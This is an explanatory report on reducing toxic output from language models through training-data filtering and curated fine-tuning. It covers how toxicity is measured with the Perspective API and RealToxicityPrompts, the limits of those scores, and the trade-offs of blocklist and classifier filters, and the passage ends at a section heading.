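# Data filtering and fine-tuning on curated data as defences against toxic output from language models

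## Why do language models produce toxic text?

A language model estimates how likely one piece of text is to follow another and uses those estimates to write new text. Nearly all large models learn from text copied from the public web, which includes insults, slurs, threats and hateful statements, so they can write these too. Developers can defend against this through the training data in two ways. Data filtering removes offensive text before training begins. Fine-tuning on curated data trains a finished model further on a small set of examples that people individually wrote or selected to show the behaviour they want. Many of the controlled experiments on these defences date from 2020 to 2023 and used models far smaller than the commercial systems of 2026.

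### How a model learns from web text

A model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often whole words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The vocabulary typically contains tens of thousands of tokens. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers inside it. Small research models have around a hundred million parameters, while GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion.

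Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. The parameters start at random values. The training software then works through a very large text collection, and at each position it compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next. It adjusts the parameters slightly, so that this token would have had a higher probability. Repeated over the whole collection, these adjustments lower the language-modelling loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text:

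L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the collection, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the model's probability for that token given the tokens before it.

The formula is enough to explain why models learn abuse. Suppose the same opening occurs ten times in a collection, followed nine times by a friendly word and once by an insult. The loss over those ten cases is lowest when the model gives the insult a probability of one in ten. A model that gave the insult almost no probability would have a higher loss, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. The formula has no term for politeness. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) argue in *What's in the Box?* that language models have no way to judge whether what they generate is appropriate, so even a small share of undesirable training text means that undesirable output can't be ruled out.

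A base model has had only pre-training. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller dataset, which changes its parameters again. Post-training covers everything developers do to change a model's behaviour after pre-training, including fine-tuning and training on people's preferences between answers. The assistants that the public uses have gone through post-training, but most of the models in the experiments below had not.

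A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters. The software samples a continuation by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. The same prompt therefore gives different continuations on different runs, and an insult with a low probability will eventually appear if someone draws enough samples.

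### What counts as toxic

Most research on this subject uses the definition of toxicity from the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier (a program that scores how likely readers are to find a text toxic) from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The API defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Toxic generation is a model's production of such text, whether or not the prompt was toxic. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after December 31, 2026, but nearly all of the earlier work uses its definition and scores.

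The definition is broader than that of hate speech, which means attacks on people for protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. Toxicity covers casual swearing at a stranger as well as a racist threat. But the definition misses harms expressed in polite language. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, note that it leaves out harmful stereotypes and biases that appear only statistically, over many samples. For example, a model might write a thousand stories about hospitals and make the surgeon a man in nearly all of them, even though no single story would be toxic.

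Even the part of the definition about leaving a discussion is open to dispute. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which people spent less time on social media after the researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, so some toxic content evidently keeps people reading. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the definition wrongly treats a reaction that varies from reader to reader as a property of the text.

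The variation in what readers find offensive is fairly well documented. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English-language online comments on a five-point scale. Ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 possible pairings of the study's eight world regions. Participants from Arab countries and Latin America gave the highest ratings on average, and those from Oceania and the region around China gave the lowest. Half of the participants received a written definition of extremely offensive language, which narrowed the gaps between regions but did not close them.

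Differences between individuals, though, accounted for 39.5% of the variance in the ratings, against 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Groups within one country can also differ. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Black participants rated the same comments as significantly more offensive than every other racial group did, and people over 60 gave higher ratings than the middle-aged. There is no obvious way to decide whose threshold is right, and *D3CODE* (2024), another cross-cultural study of offensiveness, expressly declines to call any group's labels more correct. Any percentage of "toxic documents" therefore depends on whose ratings it is based on.

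### How much toxic text the collections contain

The largest source of training text is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Refined versions of it made up over 80% of the training text of GPT-3 and of Meta's first Llama model, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Developers usually mix this text with books, academic papers and computer code. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes three well-known mixtures, ranging from 300 billion tokens (the Pile) to 7 trillion (Nemotron-CC), and lists toxic language among their contents.

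The most cited measurement of toxicity in training data comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues examined the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2 (2019) and OpenWebText, an open imitation of it. Each collection holds about 8 million English documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues scored the documents with the Perspective API and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. By that standard, 2.1% of OpenWebText was toxic, and 4.3% of GPT-2's training text, or roughly 340,000 documents.

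The higher figure for OpenAI's collection is surprising, because OpenAI had applied a blocklist (a list used to decide which documents to remove) of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit forums, and OpenWebText's makers had not. A collection can therefore still contain a good deal of abuse after filtering with a blocklist. The comparison does not show that the blocklist was useless, however, because the two collections overlap by only about 29% and cover somewhat different periods.

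Gehman and colleagues traced at least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, which they give as 3% of the collection, to links on forums that Reddit had since banned or quarantined (restricted access to). GPT-2's training text included at least 40,000 documents shared on one quarantined political forum and 4,000 from a banned white-nationalist one. Documents from such forums were markedly more toxic than the rest. These counts are lower bounds because OpenAI's collection has no record of where its links appeared, and the researchers could trace only the documents that it shares with OpenWebText.

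*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent figures. It sampled a million pages each from Common Crawl and two cleaned collections derived from it: C4 (2019), which was filtered with a word blocklist, and FineWeb (2024). OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each page according to written instructions. The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones.

| Collection | Measured by | What counted | Share of documents |
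|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Gehman and colleagues | Perspective score of 0.5 or more | 2.1% |
| GPT-2's training text | Gehman and colleagues | Perspective score of 0.5 or more | 4.3% |
| C4 | Welbl and colleagues | Perspective score of 0.5 or more | 0.6% |
| Common Crawl | Luccioni and Viviano | Hate speech, by three different detectors | 4.0–6.4% |
| Common Crawl | Mendu and colleagues | Any of five kinds of harm | 4.1% |
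| C4 | Mendu and colleagues | Any of five kinds of harm | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | Mendu and colleagues | Any of five kinds of harm | 3.9% |

The rows should not be read as a trend, because most of what the 2025 study counts as harm falls outside toxicity as Perspective measures it. The study covers hate and violence, sexual content, illegal activity, self-harm, and what the researchers call ideological harm, such as medical disinformation. Hate and violence alone made up 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of C4 and FineWeb.

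That 0.2% is at most a twentieth of the share Luccioni and Viviano found for hate speech in the same archive. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Luccioni and Viviano used word lists and classifiers trained on social media, and these also flagged pornography that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. Mendu and colleagues put neutral discussion of hateful material, such as a news report about a riot, in a separate class that is not included in the table. Their labelling also caught only 61% of the pages in a test set that human experts had marked as toxic for hate and violence.

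Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any input, a limit absent from Jigsaw's published documentation. Percentages of toxic documents based on Perspective scores may therefore describe little more than the documents' opening lines, unless researchers split long documents before scoring them.

The true share of toxic text in training data is uncertain, somewhere between a fraction of one per cent and several per cent, and depends heavily on how toxicity is defined. Even a small share is a lot of text. One per cent of 7 trillion tokens is 70 billion tokens, several times the whole 40-gigabyte collection used to train GPT-2.

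### From the collection to the output

If models learn toxicity from their data, a base model should produce some toxic text even without a prompt. Gehman and colleagues tested this by sampling unprompted passages of up to 20 tokens. For the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the chance that at least one passage in 25 would score as toxic was 0.33. Since all 25 start from the same point, we can find the chance q that a single passage is toxic by solving 1 − (1 − q)²⁵ = 0.33, which gives about 1.6%. Welbl and colleagues ran the same test on a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on C4 and got 0.16, or about 0.7% per passage. The model trained on cleaner text produced toxic passages less often, as one would expect, but the two models also differ in size and design.

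In a better-controlled comparison, Gehman and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 further on about 150,000 of the most toxic documents in OpenWebText, and another copy on as many of the least toxic. In the same unprompted test, the figure rose from 0.33 to 0.93 for the first copy and fell to 0.09 for the second. Since both copies began as the same model and received similar amounts of text, the difference has to come from the documents, although toxic and clean documents will also differ in subject and style.

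Prompts matter as much as data. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of non-toxic ones. GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many parameters but did no better overall, with rates of 87% and 50%. Some of the harmless-looking prompts that led every model in the study to produce toxic text ended inside an open quotation or partway through a stock phrase. Next-token prediction would be expected to have this result, since such openings are sometimes followed by abuse on the web.

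### Where the two defences act

Data filtering happens before pre-training and changes what the model first learns. A developer who later wants a stricter filter has to repeat pre-training, the most expensive stage of training. Fine-tuning on curated data is meant to change the behaviour of a model whose parameters already reflect its pre-training data. It needs far less text and computing power than pre-training, and a developer can apply it to a model that someone else has trained. Output filters check a model's text and block it if it is toxic, while decoding methods alter how tokens are chosen during sampling. Neither changes the training data or the parameters.

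Researchers disagree about whether it matters that one defence comes early and the other late. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue that it matters a great deal, because unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them and later training suppresses them only superficially. This argument favours the pre-training method they were proposing, but the results of Gehman and colleagues give it some support. Even after they had trained a copy of GPT-2 further on clean documents, at least one of its 25 continuations was toxic for 59% of toxic prompts.

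## How is toxic output measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

A single experiment on toxic generation can produce over two million short texts, far too many for people to read, so researchers use a toxicity classifier to count the toxic ones. Most work on these defences uses the Perspective API as the classifier and takes its prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the test set that Gehman and colleagues released with their 2020 paper. The reliability of any claim that a defence "halves toxicity" is therefore limited by the quality of both tools.

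### Training the Perspective API

Jigsaw launched the API in 2017 to help websites moderate readers' comments. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs its design from interviews and published documents. Paid online workers rated comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label. A neural network then learned to predict the label from the text alone.

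The workers' instructions did not quite match Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity. That definition requires a comment to be both offensive and likely to make someone leave the discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that workers could label a comment toxic if it met either condition. The classifier therefore learned a somewhat broader category than the published definition describes.

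The classifier does well on comments like those it was trained on. Gehman and colleagues give an AUC of 0.97 for the version they used, which means that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one 97% of the time. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version trained on 38 million labelled records in many languages. Its AUC on English comments sent to the API was 0.977, against 0.974 for the old version, so the gain was mostly in other languages.

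The AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks texts. It would stay the same if every score were halved, so it doesn't show what a particular score means.

### What a score of 0.7 means

Perspective gives text a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that a reader would find it toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. In an example from the API's documentation, reproduced in a GitHub discussion, "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 because 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. A blunt but minor insult can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half of its readers miss.

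Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the texts that score 0.7 are toxic. Jigsaw calibrated Perspective with isotonic regression, which uses labelled comments to fit a function from the network's raw output to the observed share of toxic comments. The function can never assign a lower probability to a higher output. Gehman and colleagues cite this calibration as their reason for reading the score as a probability.

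That reading is only safe for some collections. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw calibrated the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, which hardly any real collection is. Bayes' rule gives the correction. If π is the share of toxic texts in a collection, then for a text with score s:

odds that the text is toxic = s/(1 − s) × π/(1 − π)

If half the texts in the collection are toxic, a text that scores 0.7 has a 70% chance of being toxic, as intended. If a tenth are toxic, the odds are 2.33 × 0.11, or 0.26, which is a chance of about 21%. If 2% are toxic, the chance is below 5%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the calculation assumes that the toxic and harmless texts resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset in everything but their proportions.

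Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, sampled 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election, taking 50 from each of 20 equal bands of Perspective's scale. Five trained annotators labelled each tweet. A Perspective score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2 that most annotators would call the tweet toxic. The scores were better at ranking tweets by toxicity, with an AUC of 0.899.

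The number of texts counted as toxic also depends on the threshold. Vidgen and colleagues counted two toxic tweets for one candidate, Ivan Lewis, with a threshold of 0.8 and ten with 0.7. Most studies of language models use 0.5.

### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Gehman and colleagues built their test set from sentences in OpenWebText. They scored the sentences with Perspective, divided the scale into four equal ranges, and took 25,000 sentences from each. They then cut every sentence in half, scored the halves separately, and used the first half as a prompt, which averaged about 12 tokens. This gave 21,744 toxic prompts, with scores above 0.5, and 77,272 non-toxic ones.

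Half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only 22% of the prompts did, because the offensive words usually fall in one half of a sentence. More than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must therefore be the openings of sentences that were toxic as a whole. For a model trained on similar web pages, an insult may well be a likely continuation. Results for the non-toxic prompts are thus a poor guide to how often a model would be abusive in ordinary use.

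To test a model, the researchers sample 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and score each continuation without its prompt. At every step the software first discards the least likely tokens, which together hold about a tenth of the probability. Two metrics summarise the scores. With M prompts, and sᵢⱼ for the score of continuation j of prompt i, they are:

expected maximum toxicity = (1/M) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

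toxicity probability = the share of prompts i for which maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations counts as toxic. The table gives the results for five models without any treatment. CTRL starts each text from a code for the kind of writing wanted, and the researchers ran it once with its code for web text and once with its code for Wikipedia.

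| Model | Parameters | Expected maximum toxicity (toxic / non-toxic prompts) | Toxicity probability (toxic / non-toxic prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 117 million | 0.78 / 0.58 | 0.90 / 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.75 / 0.51 | 0.88 / 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.75 / 0.52 | 0.87 / 0.50 |
| CTRL, web text | 1.63 billion | 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 1.63 billion | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.44 |

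The five models had similar toxicity scores. Even asking for Wikipedia's style lowered the scores only slightly when the model had a prompt to continue. For 1,225 of the prompts, each model produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more.

### From 25 samples to one

GPT-3's toxicity probability of 0.50 on non-toxic prompts does not mean that half of its continuations were toxic. The formula from the unprompted test, 1 − (1 − p)²⁵, shows how quickly a small chance p per continuation adds up over 25 samples:

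| Chance that one continuation is toxic | Chance of at least one in 25 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 93% |

By the formula, GPT-3's toxicity probability of 0.50 on non-toxic prompts corresponds to a chance of about 2.7% that any one continuation is toxic, and its 0.87 on toxic prompts to 7.8%. The score rises more slowly as it nears 1, so halving the chance per continuation from 10% to 5% lowers the score by less than a quarter, while halving it from 1% to 0.5% lowers the score by almost half. A defence that removes the same proportion of toxic continuations from both kinds of prompt can therefore look weaker on toxic prompts.

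Welbl and colleagues found that a model trained on strictly filtered data had a toxicity probability of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts, compared with 0.44 for a model trained on unfiltered data. If every prompt were equally likely to produce toxic text, the chance of any single continuation being toxic would have fallen from 2.3% to 0.7%, or by roughly a factor of three.

But prompts differ in how likely they are to lead to toxic text. Suppose that half of them never do and the other half are equally risky. For the toxicity probability to be 0.44, each continuation of a risky prompt must then have an 8.1% chance of being toxic, which averages 4.1% over all prompts. A toxicity probability of 0.17 likewise corresponds to an average of 0.8%, so the improvement is a factor of five. The simple formula gives the lowest average rate consistent with a given toxicity probability, and the true rate is higher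 whenever prompts differ, so readers can't work out the size of the reduction from the published metric alone.

Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of samples. Without a prompt, GPT-2 scored 0.44 for 25 samples and 0.65 for 100. Using 25 samples is a convention, but there is reason to look at the worst of many outputs, because a service with millions of users generates a great many.

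A more direct measure is toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that count as toxic. It is the main toxicity metric in HELM, Stanford University's public comparison of language models, which samples five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) lists toxic fractions for some models individually, and these range from about 2% to 11%. A toxic fraction is easier to interpret than a toxicity probability of 0.50, but the older studies of filtering and fine-tuning seldom report it.

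### Checking the scores against people

Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's judgements with those of three of their own team on 100 documents from OpenWebText and 100 passages generated by GPT-2. Agreement was 88% on the web documents and 80% on GPT-2's text. With so few texts, a gap of eight percentage points could be chance. But the correlation between the team's judgements and Perspective's scores fell further, from 0.83 to 0.65, which suggests that Perspective is less reliable on machine-written text. Percentage agreement is also a lenient standard when most texts are harmless, since a program that never flagged anything would agree with people most of the time.

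Welbl and colleagues ran a larger study that tested both treated and untreated models. For each model they selected 300 continuations, including many with high scores, because a random sample from a treated model would have contained hardly any. At least three people from a pool of 49 judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. The researchers then weighted the results to correct for the extra high-scoring texts.

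On average, defences that lowered Perspective's scores also lowered human ratings of toxicity, so the reductions these studies report are not simply an artefact of the classifier. For the untreated model, people were also more likely to find a text toxic if it had a higher score.

The scores were much less reliable for individual texts from the treated models. Welbl and colleagues found that, after strong treatment, people judged most continuations scoring above 0.75 to be harmless. The share of high-scoring texts that were harmless rose as the treatment became stronger or combined several methods.

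We would expect this of any imperfect classifier. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and mistakenly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of a model's output is toxic, about 83% of the flagged texts are toxic. If a defence reduces the toxic share to 0.2%, only about 15% of them are. The classifier's error rates haven't changed, but there are far fewer toxic texts to flag, so most of the flagged texts are now harmless.

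Sampling 25 times compounds the effect of the classifier's false alarms. With a 1% false alarm rate, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 0.22, higher than the strictly filtered model's 0.17. Below some level, the metric mostly counts the classifier's errors, and lowering the score further may make no difference that readers would notice.

The errors also followed a pattern. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Jigsaw had known about this kind of mistake for years. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that in Perspective's training data, most of the comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender by name had toxic labels, so the network learned to associate those words with abuse. Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw responded by adding Wikipedia articles containing such words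 as examples of harmless text, and used a hand-made list of 51 identity terms to measure progress. Welbl and colleagues' result suggests that this did not fully solve the problem.

Dialect has a similar effect. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the untreated model's toxicity probability was 0.72 for tweets in African-American English and 0.59 for tweets in an English closer to that of white Americans. Human raters gave 100 continuations from each group almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10. Most of the apparent difference may therefore have come from the classifier.

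Very short samples also cause errors. Twenty tokens often give too little context to judge, and a word cut off partway can look like an obscenity. When Welbl and colleagues repeated their measurements on longer passages with the unfinished last sentence removed, the overall pattern was similar, and the classifier's scores tended to match human ratings more closely.

False alarms make treated models look worse than they are, but a classifier can also miss abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite work in which Perspective missed implicit hate speech, which readers need background knowledge to recognise, and scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97. Misses are especially hard to detect when researchers use the same classifier to filter the training data and grade the finished model, as Welbl and colleagues did. A hateful document that Perspective scores as clean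 stays in the training data, and if the model learns to write in the same way, Perspective scores its output as clean too. Human raters can catch these misses only if they review plenty of low-scoring texts.

Human ratings are an imperfect standard because raters disagree. In the election study, individual annotators called between 12 and 103 of the same 1,000 tweets toxic. Welbl and colleagues found that agreement among their raters was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that adjusting classifiers to individual readers improved their accuracy by 86% on average. With disagreement this wide, no single score can match every reader's judgement, and a classifier can at best predict how a particular group would rate a text.

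### Scores that changed without notice

Results from 2020 and 2022 are also hard to compare, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time and did not always announce it. Users could not request an earlier version.

Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the unchanged RealToxicityPrompts texts again in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). The original scores put 25,000 sentences in the highest quarter of the scale, and the new scores put only 5,228 there.

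The drop matters more because it was uneven across models. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of the 37 models in HELM, which was then only about six months old. The toxic fraction changed for 13 of them, mostly those that had been in the comparison longest, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic fraction went from 10.7% to 9.0%.

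The same problem can also affect research on defences. The paper introducing one method, UDDIA, compared its new results with rival methods' scores from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods within months of UDDIA's publication, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. But it compared less well with the other methods than it had in the original paper, because their older scores came from a version of the classifier that gave the same text higher toxicity scores.

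Welbl and colleagues likewise took their figures for GPT-2 from the 2020 paper. Part of the difference in the unprompted test between GPT-2 (0.33) and their own untreated model (0.16) could therefore come from changes in the API rather than from the cleaner training text. Comparisons within a study are much safer if the researchers scored all the models at about the same time. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish the generated texts with the date of scoring, and to rescore other people's texts before comparing results.

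Many researchers rescored the continuations but kept the published labels for the prompts. Under the newer classifier, some of the prompts labelled toxic were no longer toxic, and including these milder prompts lowered the average score for the toxic group. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both the prompts and the continuations, the models looked more toxic than when only the continuations were rescored.

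### After Perspective

Jigsaw is closing Perspective, so nobody will be able to rescore anything with it from 2027. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. It offers no help with moving to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective API. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. Once the service closes, no one can verify those scores or extend the comparisons to new models. To reduce this problem, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts. Users have to fetch those from the original datasets, and some texts from social media may have disappeared.

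Several tools can partly replace Perspective, but Hartmann and colleagues find problems with each. Detoxify, the open classifier that researchers use most, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, while Perspective covered eighteen, and according to its documentation it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. OpenAI's free moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, but OpenAI can replace the underlying model without changing its name, which would repeat the problem with Perspective's updates.

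Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models adapted to judge text. Anyone can download them and keep a fixed copy, and the user supplies the definition of harmful content as written instructions. Researchers can therefore state exactly what they counted as toxic, but two studies that use the same judge can get different results because their instructions are worded differently.

It is much less clear how well the replacements agree with people. Hartmann and colleagues compared the replacements' designs but did not test them against human ratings. GPT-4o missed many of the hateful and violent pages in a test by Mendu and colleagues, which is a reason for caution. That test used whole web pages and a different definition, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4o would do on 20-token continuations. For now, researchers need to check a replacement's scores on the kind of text their study measures.

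The election study suggests a way to do this with only 1,000 labelled tweets. Vidgen and colleagues used the labels to convert Perspective's scores into probabilities that matched their annotators' judgements, fitting the conversion on 80% of the tweets and testing it on the rest. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual label, fell from 0.25 to 0.06. Additional labels helped less as the total approached 1,000. A research group could do the same with Detoxify or Llama Guard, but would need to repeat it for strongly treated models because their flagged texts are often harmless.

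Current models can still be compared with older ones. The continuations that GPT-3 and the other models wrote in 2020 are available, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them three years later. A new classifier can score them alongside the output of a current model. The published figure of 0.50 would no longer be the baseline, but the same classifier would have scored both models.

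## How is offensive text found and removed from training data?

Training collections are too large for people to read. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the open model of the same name, reports that 38.7 billion web documents remained after the first round of filtering. Developers therefore use software to find offensive documents by their web addresses, their vocabulary, or their score from a toxicity classifier. Most of these methods delete the whole document, though a more recent alternative rewrites it.

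### Lists of web addresses

An address filter removes a document if its web address is on a list of unwanted sites or contains a banned word. This takes very little computation because the software doesn't have to examine the page itself. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024), the makers of FineWeb and of Meta's Llama 3 used such lists.

Lists of blocked web addresses work best against pornography, which tends to have websites of its own. They do little about abuse on ordinary sites, since a hateful comment thread under a newspaper article has the same domain as the newspaper. Filtering by address can also remove harmless pages. For example, a rule that searched addresses for the letters "sex" would remove the entire website of the University of Sussex.

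DeepMind filtered the training text of its model Gopher (2021) with SafeSearch, Google's tool for hiding explicit search results. Arnett and colleagues point out that SafeSearch mainly filters pornography. It is also proprietary, so outside researchers can't inspect its rules or repeat the filtering.

### Word blocklists

A word blocklist filters pages by the words they contain. The makers of C4 removed every page that contained any entry from a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", regardless of the page's length or the word's context. The team that assembled the BLOOM model's training text used a milder rule, removing documents only if they had a high proportion of words associated with pornographic spam.

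Word lists miss hateful text that avoids the listed words. They also remove pages that quote a slur to discuss it, and a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities. Word lists also make mistakes on older text because words change meaning. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of a listed word that is now an insult to women, all referring to a female dog or another animal.

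Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to count harmful pages separately from pages that discuss harm neutrally. Their figures give some idea of how well the two kinds of list work.

| Collection | Main filter for offensive text | Harmful sexual content | Harmful hate and violence | Neutral text about hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | None | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | Word blocklist | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
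| FineWeb | Address list | 0.9% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

Harmful sexual content is much rarer in the two filtered collections, C4 and FineWeb, but hate and violence are no rarer. The comparison is rough because both collections also went through other filters and GPT-4o missed many hateful pages. Still, one would expect this result from lists that mostly target pornography.

The last column shows a difficulty for every kind of filter. In C4, neutral text about hate and violence is about nine times as common as text that promotes them, so a filter that couldn't tell the two apart would mostly remove news, history and criticism of racism.

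### Classifiers with a threshold

A toxicity classifier can take context into account. The developer runs it over the training data and removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Running a large language model on billions of pages would cost too much, so researchers often use one to label a sample, then train a much smaller classifier to predict those labels.

Mendu and colleagues built their classifier, HarmFormer, in this way. It has 149 million parameters, and they trained it on 253,000 web pages that GPT-4o had labelled. For each of five kinds of harm, HarmFormer labels a page as safe, topical (neutral discussion of the harm) or toxic. A developer can then remove the toxic pages and keep the topical ones.

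A filter's recall is the share of toxic documents that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are toxic. HarmFormer had a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.88 for all five harms combined. For hate and violence, the category closest to the subject of this report, recall was only 0.44 and precision 0.59. Most of its false alarms were news reports that described a hateful incident without endorsing it.

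Even these figures may be too high, because the test measured agreement with GPT-4o, which made some labelling errors. On a separate set of 491 pages that experts had labelled, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages and Perspective found 51%. Mendu and colleagues did not train a language model on text filtered with HarmFormer, so the effect of this filtering on toxic generation is unknown.

Classifiers also do badly on text unlike their training examples. Arnett and colleagues wanted to filter Common Corpus, a collection made up largely of old, out-of-copyright books and newspapers. An existing classifier for web text gave high toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to harmless uses of words such as "fear" and "army". Scanning errors in the texts also made filtering harder.

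Arnett and colleagues trained their own open classifier, Celadon, on more than 640,000 passages from material in nine languages. It rates each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of bias, based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. A passage that mentions a stereotype objectively should get 0, while one that openly promotes hatred should get 3. The scale lets a developer treat mild and severe cases differently. Arnett and colleagues propose keeping mildly toxic passages with a content warning and having a language model rewrite the worst.

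Meta's Llama 3.1 labelled Celadon's training data. To check the labelling, the researchers annotated only 15 passages themselves, which they used to choose the labelling model and refine its instructions. Llama 3.1 agreed well with their annotations, but it was very sensitive to any description of violent events, and Celadon is likely to have the same fault because it was trained on those labels.

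### What a threshold does to a million documents

As with the scoring of model output, a filter's results depend on how common toxic text is. Suppose 2.1% of a collection of 1,000,000 documents are toxic, the share that Mendu and colleagues found for all five harms in C4. Suppose also that a classifier flags 90% of the toxic documents and 3% of the harmless ones, rates invented here for illustration.

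The filter removes 18,900 of the 21,000 toxic documents and 29,370 of the 979,000 harmless ones. This shrinks the collection by 4.8% and cuts the toxic share from 2.1% to 0.22%. But about 61% of the removed documents are harmless, even though the classifier mislabels only 3% of harmless documents.

In general, if π is the toxic share before filtering, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless documents that the classifier flags), then:

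toxic share after filtering = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Lowering the threshold raises both r and f. The next table compares the filter above with a more lenient one and a stricter one, again with invented rates.

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Toxic documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Toxic share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
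| Lenient | 60% | 0.5% | 12,600 | 4,895 | 0.85% |
| Middle | 90% | 3% | 18,900 | 29,370 | 0.22% |
| Strict | 97% | 10% | 20,370 | 97,900 | 0.07% |

Each step to a stricter filter removes fewer additional toxic documents and discards more harmless ones for each. Moving from the lenient filter to the middle one removes about four harmless documents for every extra toxic one, and moving from the middle filter to the strict one removes about 47. How strict the filter should be depends on how much harm the remaining toxic documents do and how useful the harmless ones are for training.

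A recall of 90% is also optimistic for hateful text. A million pages of C4 include 3,000 that promote hate or violence, and a filter with HarmFormer's measured recall of 44% would miss 1,680 of them.

### Combining cheap and expensive checks

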